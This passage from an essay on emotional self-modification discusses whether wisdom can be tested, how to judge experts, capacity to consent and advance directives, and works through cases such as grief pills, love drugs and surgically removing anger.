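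People would therefore need a way to amend the rules, and Pettit would want them to be able to do it themselves. But the mind enforcing the rules would still have to be powerful enough to stop anyone from breaking them, so people would depend on it to accept their amendments. They would also have to decide who could vote. If most voters had already changed their emotions, they might relax the rules on further changes and be pleased with the result. Requiring a separate majority among people who hadn't changed theirs would slow this down, but it would also let a small group stop everyone else from changing further.

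## Who could be judged wise enough, and what could stand in for wisdom?

If the most dangerous emotional changes had the hardest locks, as Yudkowsky suggests, somebody would have to decide who was ready to open them. We already make decisions like this about drivers. Examiners roughly agree on what good driving is and can watch it from the passenger seat, and insurers can check whether people who pass easily have fewer accidents than people who only just pass. A test of wisdom would need a definition that people accept, a way to observe wisdom, and scores that stay fairly stable. It would also need evidence that people who pass make better decisions about their emotions.

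### How psychologists measure wisdom

Psychologists published the first formal definition and test of wisdom in 1990. Since then there have been almost as many definitions as teams of researchers, according to Dong, Weststrate and Fournier's *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (2023). In 2019 some of these researchers met in Toronto to agree on one, and Igor Grossmann and his colleagues published the result in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). In their model, wisdom is morally grounded reasoning about problems that can affect other people. A wise person considers several points of view, knows the limits of her knowledge and adapts her answer to the circumstances. She also wants to find the truth and to balance her own interests against other people's.

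The moral part of the definition excludes a swindler who is good at seeing things from his victim's point of view. But it also means that people who disagree about morals may disagree about who is wise.

In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, researchers measure wisdom by asking people to think aloud about a problem, such as what one could consider and do when a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answers on five criteria, including knowledge of life, tolerance of other people's values and the ability to handle uncertainty. Someone who only says that 15 is too young would presumably score worse than someone who asks where the girl lives and why she is in a hurry.

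Asking people about themselves is easier, but wise people who know their own faults may rate themselves lower than fools do. In *Wisdom, bias, and balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking people to recall a difficult conflict from their own lives, then answer 21 questions about how they thought at the time, such as whether they put themselves in the other person's shoes. Data from 4,463 people suggested that this scale avoids several biases, including self-deception, that distort more general questionnaires.

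Answers to the 21 questions are consistent with one another, but a person's score can change a lot over time. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports a correlation of 0.48 between scores two years apart, so the first score accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in the second. Correlations with other measures of wisdom are even lower, between 0.19 and 0.39, so two tests could easily pick different people. Brienza and colleagues conclude that measuring someone once may not be enough to show how wise they generally are.

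Some of this variation may be real, because people are wiser about some things than others. *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* (Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes, 2020) points out that people tend to reason more wisely about social problems than personal ones, although they know more about the personal ones. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* adds that strong emotion may stop people from using the wisdom they show in tests. Paul might give an excellent answer about the 15-year-old girl and still handle Ruth's dinner badly.

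Dong and colleagues combined dozens of studies and found that people with higher wisdom scores tend to be more open to experience and to have greater well-being, especially a sense of personal growth. This doesn't show that wisdom made their lives better, since a good life may also make it easier to be wise. A minimum age would not be a good substitute for a test, because wisdom doesn't uniformly increase with age, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

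The choice of test also affects what kind of person looks wise. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures in a sample that included 47 people whom others had nominated as wise. One questionnaire had six significant links with people's values, while the three tests that set problems had one in total. Brienza's scale gives marks for seeking a compromise, so a woman who refused to compromise with someone who had wronged her would score lower, even if Srinivasan thought she was right to refuse.

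None of this research has tested whether high scorers make better decisions about changing their own emotions, so an examiner who used these tests to grant licences would be guessing that they do.

### Why a good test would pass the wrong people

Suppose psychologists invented a good test of wisdom. A thousand people want a permanent change to their emotions, and 50 of them are wise enough to choose well. The test is right 90 per cent of the time, both for the 50 and for the other 950.

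| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise enough | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not wise enough | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 people who pass, or about 32 per cent, are wise enough. The test is still informative, since someone who passes is far more likely to be wise than someone chosen at random, and someone who fails almost certainly isn't. But most of the licences go to people who aren't wise enough, because they far outnumber those who are.

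A second, equally accurate test would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. About 40 of the wise and 10 of the others would pass both, so 80 per cent of the licences would go to the right people. But about 10 wise people would now miss out, and someone who charmed one examiner would probably charm the next. People who badly wanted the treatment could also pay for coaching in how to sound humble, which isn't very hard to learn.

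### It takes some wisdom to judge wisdom

Somebody would have to know who was wise before they could find out that a test was right 90 per cent of the time. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks a similar question about how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, when he doesn't know enough to judge the dispute himself. The layperson could consider how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualifications each has, whether either has something to gain, and how often each has been right before.

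Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, most people can't check her calculations, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether it happens. If her predictions keep coming true, a layperson can tell that she is an expert without becoming one himself. Similarly, if a friend's advice about quarrels has often worked for Paul, he has some reason to listen to her about jealousy.

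The philosopher Neil Levy is less hopeful. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he points out that if your new brake pads work, you know that your mechanic can fit them, but not that you needed them. Similarly, a surgeon who had removed jealousy from a hundred patients without complications would have shown only that she could do it. To know whether the patients were better off, Paul would have to know how much jealousy a good marriage needs, which is what he wanted an expert to tell him. Levy adds that in lasting disputes the two sides often disagree about what counts as success. Pearce and Kahane would disagree about whether a drug that kept a widower calm at his wife's funeral had succeeded.

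Counting satisfied patients may not help either. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement is no extra evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong. A second opinion adds evidence only if the person is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. If a treatment makes people approve of it whether or not it helped them, a thousand grateful patients are no better evidence than one.

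Paul should also ask who paid for the research. Goldman cites a comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions.

Levy concludes that evidence of this kind mostly lets us extend the trust we already have to new people. Paul's friends will probably lead him to sensible advisers if they are sensible themselves, but they may lead him to foolish ones if they are not. He therefore needs some wisdom to find a wise adviser.

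He doesn't need as much as the adviser has, though. People can often recognise good advice they could not have thought of themselves. Dong and colleagues report that when untrained people rate answers to problems like the one about the 15-year-old girl, their ratings agree fairly well with those of trained raters. This shows that people share an idea of wisdom, although the idea could be wrong. It also concerns familiar problems such as early marriage, so it may be a poor guide to whether someone should acquire an emotion nobody has had.

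### Capacity to consent

Doctors avoid the problem of judging wisdom by applying a lower standard. Before an operation, they check only whether the patient has the capacity to consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, she has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate her decision. Doctors must assume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence that she doesn't, and they can't conclude that she lacks it just because her decision is unwise.

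In 1993 the High Court in London considered the case of a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had a gangrenous foot, and a surgeon thought he had only a 15 per cent chance of surviving unless she amputated his leg below the knee. He refused. He had paranoid schizophrenia and wrongly believed that he had been a great doctor, but the court found that he understood the choice and was entitled to make it. The court didn't have to decide whether refusing was wise. He kept his leg and survived, but that doesn't show that he chose wisely.

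This standard lets nearly every adult make her own decisions, and it gives doctors little room to impose their values on her. It works less well when there isn't much information to understand. If a woman wants an entirely new emotion, her doctor can only tell her that nobody knows what it will be like. She may understand this perfectly and accept the risk, but her understanding doesn't make a good outcome more likely.

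### Rules that need less wisdom

People who can't be sure of choosing wisely can still follow rules that make mistakes less likely or easier to correct. Yudkowsky, for example, advises changing surroundings before minds, and preferring small mental changes to big ones. His reason, given in *31 Laws of Fun*, is that anyone who imagines redesigning a mind is going beyond what they can properly imagine.

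Suppose a woman is miserable because her boss bullies her. She could take a drug that made her mind less, or find another job. If she changes jobs, she can judge the result with the same feelings she had before, and she doesn't dull an unhappiness that fits her situation. But a rule that favors changing the situation is less useful when the situation is fine and the emotion is the problem, and it can be unfair to other people. Paul, for example, could change his situation by asking Ruth never to have dinner with a colleague again.

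A small mental change usually does less harm if it is a mistake, but many small changes can add up to a large one, as they did for Gandhi. Paul should therefore compare the result of each new change with how he was at the start, not just with how he was last month.

A trial period helps Paul find faults, but only those that appear quickly and that he can still recognise. He may also refuse to end the trial. In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky asks why an earlier self's wish to change back should bind the later one. If the effects wear off by themselves, Paul will at least be back to normal when he decides whether to continue.

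He could also let someone who hasn't changed decide when to end the treatment. This protects him if he loses the feelings he needs to notice that something is wrong. But Ruth may prefer him calm, and choosing her would give her a lot of power over him. Letting her stop the next dose would be safer than letting her have him taken to hospital for an operation he no longer wants.

An advance directive may not bind a later self who won't change back, because directives are mainly for patients who have lost the capacity to decide. In England, patients who still have capacity can cancel their directives at any time, so Paul could cancel his if a treatment took away his sympathy but left him able to understand and weigh information. Dutch law goes further and lets some people with recurring mental illness agree in advance to treatment that they might refuse when ill. This is easier to justify because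 they have usually been ill before and know what they are trying to prevent.

Even when a directive applies, it isn't obvious that a person's earlier wishes should override her current ones. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to be one of the happiest people her visitor had ever met. Suppose that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease, and she now gets pneumonia. Dworkin thinks her doctors should respect her earlier wishes. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that Margo is enjoying her life now and no longer has the concerns that led her to sign. A directive that guards against a person approving of a bad change afterwards can also stop her from benefiting from a good one.

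Another rule is to accept a change only if the person approves of it both before and after. Asking Paul beforehand would exclude changes he would want only once he had been changed, and asking him again afterwards would exclude those that turned out worse than he expected. But if the treatment itself makes him approve, he will always say yes afterwards, so the second check will exclude nothing. The second check also comes too late if the change is permanent. The first check can block improvements, since a cruel man may never agree to become kinder.

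### A fear of flying

A man who hasn't seen his daughter in Australia for six years wants to get over his fear of flying. He believes planes are safe, so he has little reason to keep the fear. He could change his environment by asking her to visit him, but avoiding planes would probably keep the fear going.

A therapist treating a man's fear of flying could start by showing him pictures of planes, then have him sit in a parked one, and finally take a short flight with him. Each step is a small trial, and he can stop whenever he likes. The therapy doesn't affect his love for his daughter or his idea of a good life, so he can judge the result as well as anyone and needs only the capacity to consent.

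### Dulled grief

A doctor offers a widow a pill that will dull her grief for three months. She could first try changing her circumstances, perhaps by asking her sister to stay and letting someone else deal with the bank. If she still can't sleep or look after her children, she has a good reason to take a low dose, even though her grief fits her loss.

A trial lets her stop taking the pill, but it protects her less than it seems to, because some of what she might miss, such as her husband's funeral, will happen only once. She could decide in advance not to take the pill that day. Her sister could also watch for changes that she might not notice herself, such as never mentioning her husband. If the widow says in the spring that she is glad she took the pill, she may be right, but she won't know what the winter would have been like without it.

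### A drug to sustain love

In *Love Drugs* (2020), the philosophers Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu argue that drugs such as MDMA (ecstasy) might help some couples if used alongside counselling. They want researchers to study how drugs affect relationships as well as individual patients. They don't think people should use drugs to put up with an abusive partner, and they discuss drugs that might help someone fall out of love with one.

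Suppose Ruth has begun to love Paul less after years of his jealousy, and a doctor offers them both a drug that would revive their love. Paul's jealousy is part of Ruth's environment, so he should try to deal with it before she takes the drug. Otherwise, the drug might only help her tolerate it.

If they take the drug, they will probably both want to stay married, whether or not they should. Neither could watch over the other, since both would have changed. A counsellor could ask them to stop for a month every so often, then ask each in private whether they wanted to continue. Privacy matters because Ruth might agree just to avoid hurting Paul. The month without the drug could also be misleading if their love dropped below its old level and they restarted only to feel better.

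### Removing anger for good

A man who has hit his son twice asks a surgeon to permanently remove his ability to feel anger. He understands the operation and would probably pass a test of decision-making capacity. He could instead move out for a while, stop drinking and learn to control his temper. But he says he needs something permanent because he knows he would stop taking pills, and his son might get hurt.

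This is a serious reason to want a treatment he can't easily abandon, but it doesn't require an irreversible operation. If doctors could suppress his anger for six months with an implant, he would have no pills to forget. The implant would protect his son while the father found out what life without anger was like.

The permanent operation would make most of the safeguards useless, because nobody could reverse it for him and a directive couldn't restore what the surgeon had removed. If he were content afterwards, that would be weak evidence in its favor, since he could hardly be angry about the operation even if it had been a terrible mistake. His approval beforehand is better evidence, but he is ashamed of what he has just done and may not be thinking about the times when he will need his anger. Without it, for example, he might do too little if a teacher mistreated his son.

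The surgeon would therefore have to rely on the man's wisdom, and even with the imaginary test, about two thirds of those who passed would not be wise enough. She would do better to offer him the implant. If he renewed it for ten years, and his son, by then grown, thought him a better father, they would know far more about whether he needed his anger than she could have learned from any test at the start.
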